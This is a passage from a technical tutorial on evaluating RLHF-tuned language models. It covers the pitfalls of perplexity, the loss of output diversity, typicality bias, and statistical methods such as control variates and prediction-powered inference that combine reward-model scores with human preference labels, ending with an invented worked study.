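Matching human perplexity doesn't guarantee natural text either. To check that the code worked, Paneru also tested a smaller BART after only ten training steps. Its output had a perplexity of 26.7, slightly closer to the human value than BART-large's, but scored 30 on a standard reading-ease scale, compared with 45 for BART-large and 46 for the human text. The study had no human judges, so it shows a difference in measurable style but not whether readers found the passages less natural.

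Guo and colleagues compared answers by ChatGPT and by humans to the same questions and found that ChatGPT's had lower perplexity under GPT-2. Many of the human answers had high perplexity, which the researchers attribute to things like metaphors and unusual word choices. They then showed eight frequent ChatGPT users pairs of answers and asked which came from ChatGPT. The users were right 90% of the time on the English questions, so the more predictable text was easy for them to recognise as a machine's.

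Some detectors of machine-written text treat low perplexity as evidence that a machine wrote the text, although another test would treat it as evidence of naturalness. GPTZero, for example, uses perplexity as one of its signals (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*).

### How much variety tuning removes

Xu and Zubiaga compared base, supervised and PPO-tuned versions of Llama-7B. The share of distinct word sequences in the output was 0.42 for the base model, 0.24 for the supervised model and 0.18 for the PPO-tuned model. These figures overstate the loss of diversity, because the share falls automatically as texts get longer and the tuned models wrote much longer answers. A measure of diversity based on meaning showed no steady trend.

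They also found that the detector Fast-DetectGPT became better at spotting instruction-following answers after each tuning stage. The chance that it ranked a machine answer above a human one was 68% for the base model, 80% for the supervised model and 91% for the PPO model. The win rate on AlpacaEval also rose, from 1% to 9% to 21%, so the model with the most preferred answers was also the easiest to detect. However, the human texts in this test were answers to biomedical questions, while the models had answered general requests. In a second test, where the questions and human answers came from the same Stack Exchange dataset, detection became slightly harder after tuning, and the chance fell from 91% to 84%.

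Other studies find that the loss of variety depends on the task and the model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite work by Kirk and colleagues in which PPO reduced diversity in summarisation but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. The largest loss comes during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares base and tuned models and traces the problem to post-training. The tuned models could describe a distribution of survey answers better than they could reproduce it by repeated sampling.

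Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity as a ratio: how often two model answers to the same prompt match, divided by how often two human answers do. On three large surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models they tested started with a ratio between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers matched more often than people's. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human responses brought all four close to 1. On programming tasks, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some gave more varied answers than people did. The aim should be human levels of variety, because a model's answers can also vary too much.

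The loss can be invisible in any single text. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories and found that a few names, such as Elara and Elias, kept recurring, although one story with an Elara in it is not odd. Without any countermeasure, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. A list of banned names made the models repeat other names instead, many of which real people don't have.

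### Other ways to get a low score

Repetitive text can have low perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made GPT-2 more likely to predict it again. Suppose a sentence has an average surprise of 3 nats per token the first time it appears and 0.1 each time after that. Writing the sentence five times in a row instead of once lowers the text's perplexity from about 20 to about 2.

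If the prompt contains "My landlord won't fix the fridge", those words become easy to predict in the answer, so a summary that copies them will usually have lower perplexity than one that rephrases them. Fluent but empty explanations, such as "The bank refused the loan because the application was unsuccessful", can also score well. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) reports that tautological text can match or beat real explanations on standard metrics of this kind.

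Original phrasing can raise perplexity because it is harder to predict. "The meeting put down roots" has higher perplexity than "the meeting took a long time", although the first sentence is more likely to have come from a person.

Chat format can affect an answer's perplexity under the base model. An answer that opens with "Sure, here are three ideas" may be quite likely after a chat transcript but unlikely after a bare question on a web page. If the base model has rarely seen the markers of a chat template, including them can also raise perplexity for reasons unrelated to the answer's wording. The tester should leave the markers out of the score and give every answer the same plain-text context.

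**Tokenisation and length.** A text with a total surprise of 240 nats has a perplexity of 11 if the tokeniser splits it into 100 tokens and 7.4 if it splits it into 120. Models with different tokenisers are therefore easier to compare on surprise per character. Length matters even with one tokeniser, because later tokens can be predicted from more context, so a long answer often has a lower perplexity than a short one in the same style.

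When the base model scores its own samples at temperature 1, the KL term is zero, an advantage no other model has. At low temperatures, its samples can get very low perplexity even when they are repetitive, as with GPT-2's looping text. Scoring with a base model from another family removes this advantage but adds the differences between the two families to the KL term.

**The KL penalty in training.** The reward used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* can be rearranged as

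R(x, y) = r(x, y) + β log π_SFT(y | x) − β log π_RL(y | x)

The middle term rewards text to which the supervised model gives a high probability. The supervised model began as a copy of the base model, so the two will often give high probability to the same text. Low perplexity after such training therefore partly reflects the developers' choice of β, and it is no more independent a measure than a score from the reward model used in training. The last term rewards variety, but Skobelev and colleagues cite recent theoretical work showing that a KL penalty alone does not preserve it.

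### Does log probability predict what people prefer?

Low perplexity might still predict which answer people prefer, even if it doesn't mean the text is natural. Stiennon and colleagues tested a closely related idea by taking pairs of summaries written by the same model at a temperature of 0.7 and checking how often a labeller preferred the one with the higher log probability.

| Source of both summaries | Log probability, 1.3B scorer | Log probability, 6.7B scorer | 6.7B reward model | Another labeller |
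|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 58.7% | 61.9% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised | 54.5% | 54.3% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B RLHF-tuned | 48.0% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

Log probability was somewhat useful for judging the small supervised model's summaries but no better than chance for the RLHF-tuned model's. The standard errors are about 2 points, so 47% is not clearly below 50%. Using a larger model to compute the probabilities didn't reliably help. One plausible explanation is that the small model sometimes wrote broken summaries, which tend to get low probabilities, but that once nearly all the summaries are fluent, the remaining differences in probability have little to do with quality.

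The result doesn't carry over directly to perplexity under the base model. The scores came from supervised models trained on Reddit summaries, which should have been better than a base model at scoring summaries. The scores also seem to be totals over all the tokens, while perplexity uses the average per token. The study doesn't specify which it used, but the longer summary had the higher log probability in only 26% to 30% of the Reddit pairs, and totals tend to favor shorter summaries.

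Total log probability and perplexity can rank the same two summaries differently. A 30-token summary with an average surprise of 2.0 nats per token has a total surprise of 60 nats, while a 40-token summary with an average of 1.8 has a total of 72. The first has the higher total log probability, but the second has the lower perplexity. Labellers leaned towards longer summaries, so part of the poor agreement may arise because total log probability tends to be higher for shorter ones. Dividing by length might have improved the results, but the study doesn't show by how much.

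All the pairs also came from a single model, to keep differences between models from affecting the result. The result therefore shows how well log probability ranks one model's answers, but not whether it would correctly rank the supervised model against the RLHF-tuned one. The decomposition gives a separate reason to doubt that it would.

### Why predictable text is appealing

Raters seem to somewhat prefer predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process.

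They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher log probability per token tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated weight was 0.57 ± 0.07 under Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 under GLM 4.5 Base.

This is good evidence that people tend to rate more predictable answers higher when correctness is equal. It is weaker evidence that they like predictability for its own sake, since clear writing could be both easier to predict and more helpful. Either way, perplexity is appealing as a measure partly because a tester who looks at a few pairs will often find that people preferred the answer with lower perplexity.

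Training on such ratings would reduce variety even with a perfect reward model. *Verbalized Sampling* writes the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. If training maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from p, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the reward gives

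π*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them. Suppose the base model produces one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α is four times β, then γ is 5, and the tuned model produces the first joke 88% of the time. The average surprise of its output under the base model falls, even though the jokes are no better.

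The formula explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size here. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 are for log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so they can't simply replace α. The derivation also measures KL from the base model, whereas RLHF usually measures it from the supervised model.

Tuned models retain some of the base model's variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. That recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. A tester who measures variety with only one kind of prompt may underestimate what the model can produce, though users who ask for a single joke will still tend to get the same one.

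### What perplexity is still good for

Very high perplexity is a useful warning of garbled output. One over-optimised model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* wrote summaries full of phrases like "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp". A base model should assign most of that text very low probability. Sorting thousands of answers by perplexity and reading the highest 1% is a quick way to find corrupted text, unexpected switches of language and broken formatting, though it also picks up some answers that are merely original.

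The bottom 1% is worth reading too, because loops and long copied passages collect there. In both cases perplexity only helps the tester choose which outputs to read. The same over-optimised model also reused much of its wording from one post to the next, which no score for a single summary would reveal.

### What to measure instead

The closest replacement for low perplexity as a test of naturalness is to compare the models' answers with human answers to the same prompts. The tester scores both sets with the same base model in the same context, then compares the full distributions of scores, not just the averages. One simple way to measure the distance between the distributions is to sort each set of scores and average the absolute gaps between scores at the same rank.

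In an invented example, four human answers have average surprises of 2.0, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.9 nats per token. The base model's answers have 1.0, 2.2, 3.6 and 4.8, and the RLHF-tuned model's have 1.7, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9. The base model's mean of 2.9 matches the human mean, but its distance from the human distribution is 0.7 because its answers are either too predictable or too strange. The tuned model's distance is 1.1, and nearly all its answers are too predictable. A real test needs hundreds of answers of similar length. A large distance is a good reason to investigate, but a small one doesn't prove that the text is natural, as the barely trained BART showed.

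A tester with access to both models' token probabilities can also report entropy and KL divergence separately. The tester samples answers from the tuned model and scores each with both models. The average surprise under the tuned model estimates its entropy, and the extra surprise under the base model estimates the KL divergence. An answer that averages 0.8 nats under the tuned model and 1.8 under the base model contributes 0.8 to the entropy estimate and 1.0 to the KL estimate. The probabilities need to account for any change of temperature used in sampling, and the two models need the same tokeniser.

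Variety across samples needs no token probabilities. The tester draws N answers to a prompt and groups those that say the same thing. If group i contains c_i answers, the chance that two different answers picked at random match is

Σ c_i (c_i − 1) / [ N (N − 1) ]

Mozo Quesada and colleagues use this formula for names. If four of a model's ten answers match and the other six are all different, the result is 12/90, or 13%. If two of ten human answers match and the rest are all different, it is 2%. The model's answers then match six times as often as people's, even if each one looks natural. People also give matching answers to questions with one correct answer, so the human figure has to come from the same prompts.

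Testers have to ask people whether text seems natural, with a separate question for each meaning of the word. They can ask raters whether an answer contains language errors, and whether it would seem out of place as a reply to the message. To test whether it resembles human writing, raters can see a model's answer beside a person's and guess which is which. If the raters are right about half the time, they can't tell the difference.

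The raters need to be familiar with model output. When Guo and colleagues showed people single English answers, frequent ChatGPT users correctly identified the source 81% of the time. People who had never heard of ChatGPT were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The human answers should also be about as long as the model's. In that study, human answers averaged 143 words and ChatGPT's averaged 198, so raters may have identified some answers by length alone.

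Naturalness in this sense also differs from usefulness. The same frequent users found ChatGPT's answer more helpful than the human one 57% of the time, though only 23% of the time on medical questions. A model that summarises contracts doesn't need to pass for a person, and a tester might reasonably check only whether its answers are correct English and suit the reader. Resemblance to human writing and human variety matter much more for a model that writes fiction or stands in for survey respondents.

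## Combining reward scores with human judgements

A reward model can score thousands of pairs of answers in minutes, but its average score may be wrong by an unknown amount. Human labels are closer to what the tester wants to measure, but they are so expensive that most tests have too few of them. A tester with both can use the scores to reduce the noise in the human result without adding the reward model's bias.

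### The control-variate estimate

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, do this for win rates with control variates, a standard way to reduce the noise in an average by using a second, correlated quantity. Suppose a tester has two models' answers to 1,000 prompts and can afford 100 human labels.

1. The reward model scores both answers in all 1,000 pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each difference in score into a predicted preference between 0 and 1.
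2. The tester draws 100 pairs at random. People label each one 1 if the first model's answer is better, 0 if it is worse and 0.5 for a tie.
3. The tester calculates the mean human label, the mean prediction on the same 100 pairs and the mean prediction on all 1,000.
4. The estimated win rate is

human mean − a × (mean prediction on labelled pairs − mean prediction on all pairs)

If the human mean is 0.58, the two mean predictions are 0.66 and 0.62, and the multiplier a is 0.5, the estimate is

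0.58 − 0.5 × (0.66 − 0.62) = 0.56

By chance, the reward model favours the first model more than usual on the sampled pairs. People probably do too, so 58% is probably a little high, and the formula lowers it by half of the excess.

The reward model's bias cancels because its predictions enter the formula twice, with opposite signs. If it overrates the first model by 0.10 on every pair, removing that error would lower the two means to 0.56 and 0.52 but leave their difference at 0.04. Errors that vary from pair to pair also cancel on average if the subset is drawn at random, because its expected mean is then the same as the full set's. If the tester sent people only the pairs with the largest score gaps, the difference between the two means would no longer average zero.

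The best value of a makes the estimate as steady as possible. With z for the human label and s for the prediction, the variance of each corrected label is

Var(z − a s) = Var(z) − 2a Cov(z, s) + a² Var(s)

which is smallest at a = Cov(z, s) / Var(s). This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the labels from the scores. Putting it back into the formula gives Var(z) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between labels and predictions. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the saving is ρ². A correlation of 0.4 saves 16%, which means that 84 labels do the work of 100. A correlation of 0.2 saves only 4%.

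In practice, the tester estimates *a* from the same human labels, which introduces a slight bias. Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times on resampled data and found this bias negligible.

The 16% reduction also holds only if the tester has scored so many pairs that the mean prediction across them is practically exact. A formula in Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, implies that with n labelled pairs out of M, the variance falls by a fraction (1 − n/M)ρ². With 300 of 1,000 pairs labelled, a correlation of 0.4 reduces the variance by 11%.

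Scoring more prompts makes the estimate more precise, but the benefit soon levels off. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the precision of a product search engine from 30 human-labelled queries. Adding a language model's judgements of 60,000 more queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human labels would have. The model's judgements cost $946. Using only 3,000 queries gave almost the same standard error and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query.

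### How many labels this saves

Zhou and colleagues measured the saving on two public sets of human preferences, Chatbot Arena (about 33,000 votes on answers from 20 models) and MT-Bench (about 3,400 votes on answers from six). They calculated ρ² for each pair of models with at least 100 labels, which gave 121 pairs on Arena and 14 on MT-Bench, and then averaged the results.

| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
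|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

GPT-4 is a general language model, and the others are reward models. Without fine-tuning, the best scorers saved 12.2% of the labels, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.35. Fine-tuning on existing human votes raised the best saving to 24.8%, or a correlation of 0.50. To test each fine-tuned scorer fairly, the researchers left one language model out of the fine-tuning data, then measured the saving on comparisons involving that model.

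Even the fine-tuned Skywork model estimated the win rate poorly when used without human labels. It was still useful in the correction, which only requires a scorer whose preferences correlate with people's.

The saving can be much smaller than in the table, so it is worth estimating from a small pilot before paying for the full set of labels. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) reduced the mean squared error on the human preference data of Frick and colleagues by only 2.4% with 100 labels and 2.6% with 400. The reduction was about 10% when the task was to pick the correct answer instead of the preferred one.

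### Prediction-powered inference and error-rate correction

Much of the recent literature calls this kind of correction prediction-powered inference. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Arena win rates with GPT-4 as the scorer. This increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50%, equivalent to needing up to a third fewer labels.

The original version fixes a at 1, while a tuned version called PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance. For a single win rate, PPI++ is essentially the control-variate estimate. Tuning matters a great deal with reward models because their scores have an arbitrary scale. When van der Laan and van der Laan used 100 human labels and raw scores with a fixed at 1, the typical error in a win rate was about 70 percentage points, compared with under 4 points using the labels alone. Rescaling the scores to fit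 the labels removed the problem.

The rescaling should stay simple if there are few labels. In simulations with 20 labels, a flexible rescaling curve gave intervals that contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time. Leaving each label out when fitting the curve used to correct it raised this to 90% to 93%, but also made the intervals wider.

An older alternative, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It uses human labels to estimate how often a judge is right when people prefer the first model (q₁) and when they prefer the second (q₀). If the judge prefers the first model in a share p of all pairs, the corrected win rate is

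(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With p = 0.62, q₁ = 0.75 and q₀ = 0.60, this gives 0.22 / 0.35, or 63%. If q₀ is really 0.55, the estimate drops to 57%. A weaker judge makes the denominator smaller, so an error of this kind changes the estimate more.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. When the labels and judgements are yes-or-no and the sample is large, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as any other estimator of this general type.

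They also tried both methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with only 10% of the votes as labels. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, against 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. However, a simple interval from the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. The experiment therefore supports choosing prediction-powered inference over Rogan-Gladen, but it doesn't show a gain over using human labels alone.

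### Limits on the saving

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on any such correction when the judgements are yes-or-no. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The correction can then save at most half the labels, however many pairs the judge scores. In a preference test, a model succeeds when it wins the comparison, so a judge that agrees with people 68% of the time can save at most half the labels for a supervised model that beats its base model 82% of the time.

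The limit doesn't apply to two closely matched models, but the saving in human labels is usually small anyway. If each model wins half the time and the judge is equally reliable whichever one wins, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with Arena users on 68.3% of votes, excluding ties. Under these assumptions, that would mean a correlation of 0.37 and 13% fewer labels. Halving the number of labels would require 85% agreement.

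Disagreement between people also limits the savings. If two people agree on 70% of such pairs, the correlation between their labels is 0.4. Even a scorer that gave the exact share of people who would prefer each answer could then save no more than 40% of the labelling, because each label would still depend on who gave it.

High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human judgements needed. Suppose people prefer the tuned model on 90% of prompts, and a judge prefers it on 90% of prompts chosen at random. The two agree 82% of the time and the judge's average is right, but its choices are uncorrelated with people's. Testers should therefore report the correlation as well as the agreement rate.

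### Why each pair of models needs its own correction

A reward model's error can differ between pairs of language models, so a correction measured on one pair may not work for another. Suppose the reward model predicts that the supervised model will beat the base model 80% of the time, and people prefer it 75% of the time. If the reward model predicts that the RLHF-tuned model will beat the supervised one 70% of the time, subtracting the same 5 percentage points gives 65%. But people might prefer the tuned model only 55% of the time, because its training favoured answers that reward models overrate.

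*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why the reward model's error changes during tuning. A reward model trained on the supervised model's answers learns the best fit to those answers, which is generally not the best fit to what the tuned model writes later. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited labels on supervised answers won't fix this. The proposed remedy includes retraining the reward model during tuning, with more weight on comparisons that resemble the tuned model's current answers. In one experiment, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons with reference summaries. Updating the reference point for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method, with the reweighting, reached 71.7%. The reweighting seems to help, although each figure comes from a single run judged by a larger reward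 model.

Correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for every model can put the worse model ahead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's and put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49.

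Separate prediction-powered corrections put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points (6 to 24). The direction was right, but the estimate was too large, and doubling the number of labels gave an interval that excluded the true value. The judge did barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and separate corrections can't be relied on to fix the errors of a judge that poor. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and drawing a weaker conclusion when those rates are high or very different.

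Comparing three models in pairs therefore takes three sets of labels, or 900 judgements at 300 per pair. The tester can use the same prompts for all three sets, but can't reuse one pair's labels for another.

### When scores and people disagree

The corrected estimate gives the win rate but doesn't explain why people and the reward model differ. Comparing the RLHF-tuned model with the supervised model has four possible results. "Up" means the 95% interval is entirely above the value for no difference, and the score comes from a held-out reward model unless stated otherwise.

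When the tuned model has a higher reward score and human raters also prefer it, the most likely explanation is that its answers are better. People and reward models share some biases, though, so both results could come from longer, more confident or more flattering answers. The next tests are a comparison at equal length and a separate fact check. The tester should also check whether the tuned model scores higher on the same prompts where raters prefer it. If the correlation between score gains and human preference across prompts is near zero, the two results may have different causes, and the score adds little support to the human result.

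Sometimes the tuned model gets a higher reward score than the supervised model, but human judges show no clear preference for it. If the interval for its human win rate runs from 47% to 58%, the test may have too few labels to detect a small gain. If the interval runs from 38% to 46%, people prefer the supervised model, and over-optimisation is the most likely cause. For a training run, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends monitoring KL divergence, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences, its calibration and the answers with extreme rewards. The same checks are useful here, and the quickest is to read the 50 answers with the largest score gains. Human labels on earlier checkpoints can then show where preference peaked. If the tuned model's answers look unlike anything in the reward model's training data, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests collecting new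 comparisons on them.

Another, more favourable possibility is that the tuned model has improved in ways that raters can't see, such as making fewer factual errors in a specialist subject. Experts with access to sources can test this.

When raters prefer the tuned model but its reward score is no higher, the tester should first rule out a fault in the scoring, such as a missing end-of-text token or a template the reward model hasn't seen. The tester should also check the share of prompts on which the tuned model scores higher, in case a few very low scores are pulling down its average. If neither explains the result, the reward model may score responses on different qualities from those these raters value, or may penalise something they were wrong to like, such as flattery. Fact checks and a second group of raters would help to separate these explanations. If the score comes from the reward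 model used in training, the optimisation failed, and some other part of the training probably produced the gain in human preference.

If neither reward scores nor human judgements improve, the tuning may have changed very little. A small KL divergence and many near-identical answers would support this. The test may also be too insensitive, which the tester can check by seeing whether the same raters and reward model detect the much larger difference between the supervised and base models. Gains and losses may also cancel out, for example if the model became better at giving advice but worse at writing code. Separate results for each type of prompt would show this, though the tester should confirm any pattern on new prompts. If both measures are clearly down, the tester should look for a training fault before testing anything else.

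### A complete study

In this invented study, the base, supervised and RLHF-tuned models answer the same 1,000 requests for advice, each with a 100-word limit on the answer. The base model gets three worked examples, and the other two get their chat templates. Each model generates one answer per request at temperature 0.7. A held-out reward model scores all 3,000 answers. The tester draws 300 requests at random, and raters compare all three pairs of answers to each request without knowing which model wrote which answer.

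The tester fixes these choices before generating any answers:

- **Deciding result:** the corrected win rate of the RLHF-tuned model against the supervised model.
- **Reward model:** its name and version, and the text format it receives. If the tester picks it using pilot labels, those labels stay out of the final estimate.
- **Human labels:** the random seed for the draw, the question put to raters, and exactly 300 labels per pair. The tester doesn't stop early or add more after seeing the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most correction methods assume the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier preferences.
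- **Correction:** the formula for a, applied separately to each pair of models, with ties as half a win.
- **Length control:** logistic regression on the log of the length ratio, using the human labels.
- **Stated preference:** the 100-word limit, the script that counts words and the treatment of cut-off answers.
- **Perplexity:** the same plain-text context for every answer, including a set of human answers.

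The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. In the last two rows, the first figure belongs to the model named first.

| | Supervised v base | RLHF-tuned v supervised | RLHF-tuned v base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward difference, in points | +3.6 (3.4 to 3.8) | +1.6 (1.4 to 1.8) | +5.2 (5.0 to 5.4) |
| Predicted win rate, all 1,000 pairs | 87% | 68% | 92% |
| Predicted win rate, 300 labelled pairs | 86% | 70% | 91% |
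| Human win rate, 300 labelled pairs | 81% | 58% | 83% |
| Multiplier a | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Corrected win rate | 82% (78% to 85%) | 57% (52% to 62%) | 84% (80% to 87%) |
| Win rate at equal length | 83% (78% to 88%) | 52% (46% to 58%) | 84% (80% to 88%) |
| Answers within 100 words | 86% v 53% | 71% v 86% | 71% v 53% |
| Perplexity under the base model | 9 v 8 | 6 v 9 | 6 v 8 |

The held-out reward model gives higher scores to each later stage of training. The intervals are narrow, but they account only for variation from the choice of prompts and don't measure the reward model's bias.

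The reward model predicts that the tuned model will beat the supervised model 68% of the time, 11 points above the corrected human win rate. Its prediction for the supervised model against the base model is only 5 points too high. Applying the same 5-point correction to the tuned model would give a win rate of 63%, which is outside the interval estimated from the labels comparing the tuned and supervised models.

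**Corrected win rate.** For the deciding pair, the estimate is 0.58 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.68) = 0.57. Raters preferred the tuned model on 144 of the 300 requests and the supervised model on 96, and called 60 ties, so the variance of a label is 0.194. With a correlation of 0.4 between labels and predictions, the standard error is

√[ 0.194 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.4²) / 300 ] = 0.024

The interval excludes 50%, so people prefer the tuned model's answers. Adding the reward scores took almost no extra work and narrowed the interval slightly, from 10.0 points to 9.4, about as much as 38 more labels would have done.

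The tuned model's 84% against the base model mostly reflects supervised fine-tuning, since the supervised model already wins 82% of the time.

The tuned model's median answer is 78 words long, compared with 60 for the supervised model. At equal length, the tuned model's estimated win rate falls to 52%, with an interval from 46% to 58%. Length could account for all of the preference for the tuned model, but the tuned model could also have a real lead of several points.

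Supervised fine-tuning raised compliance with a 100-word limit from 53% to 86%, and RLHF then lowered it to 71%. Only the supervised model complied on 210 requests and only the RLHF-tuned model on 60, which gives an interval of 12 to 18 points for the drop. Some of the RLHF-tuned model's extra length is therefore text that the user had asked it not to write.

The tuned model's answers have the lowest perplexity under the base model, meaning they are the most predictable to it. The human answers have a perplexity of 14, so the tuned model's are also the furthest from human writing on this measure. This is a reason to check how varied the tuned model's answers are, but it doesn't affect the main result.

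The tester can then write:

On 1,000 requests for advice in no more than 100 words, raters preferred the RLHF-tuned model's answers to the supervised model's 57% of the time (95% interval 52% to 62%). The tuned model exceeded the word limit on 29% of requests, compared with 14% for the supervised model. At equal length, the estimated preference for the tuned model was 52% (46% to 58%), so the study does not establish whether people would still prefer its answers if they were no longer than the supervised model's.

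The reward score and human preference both rose, so the next step is to test whether the extra words in the tuned answers are useful. The editing test for padding described earlier would check this by cutting the tuned answers to 100 words.
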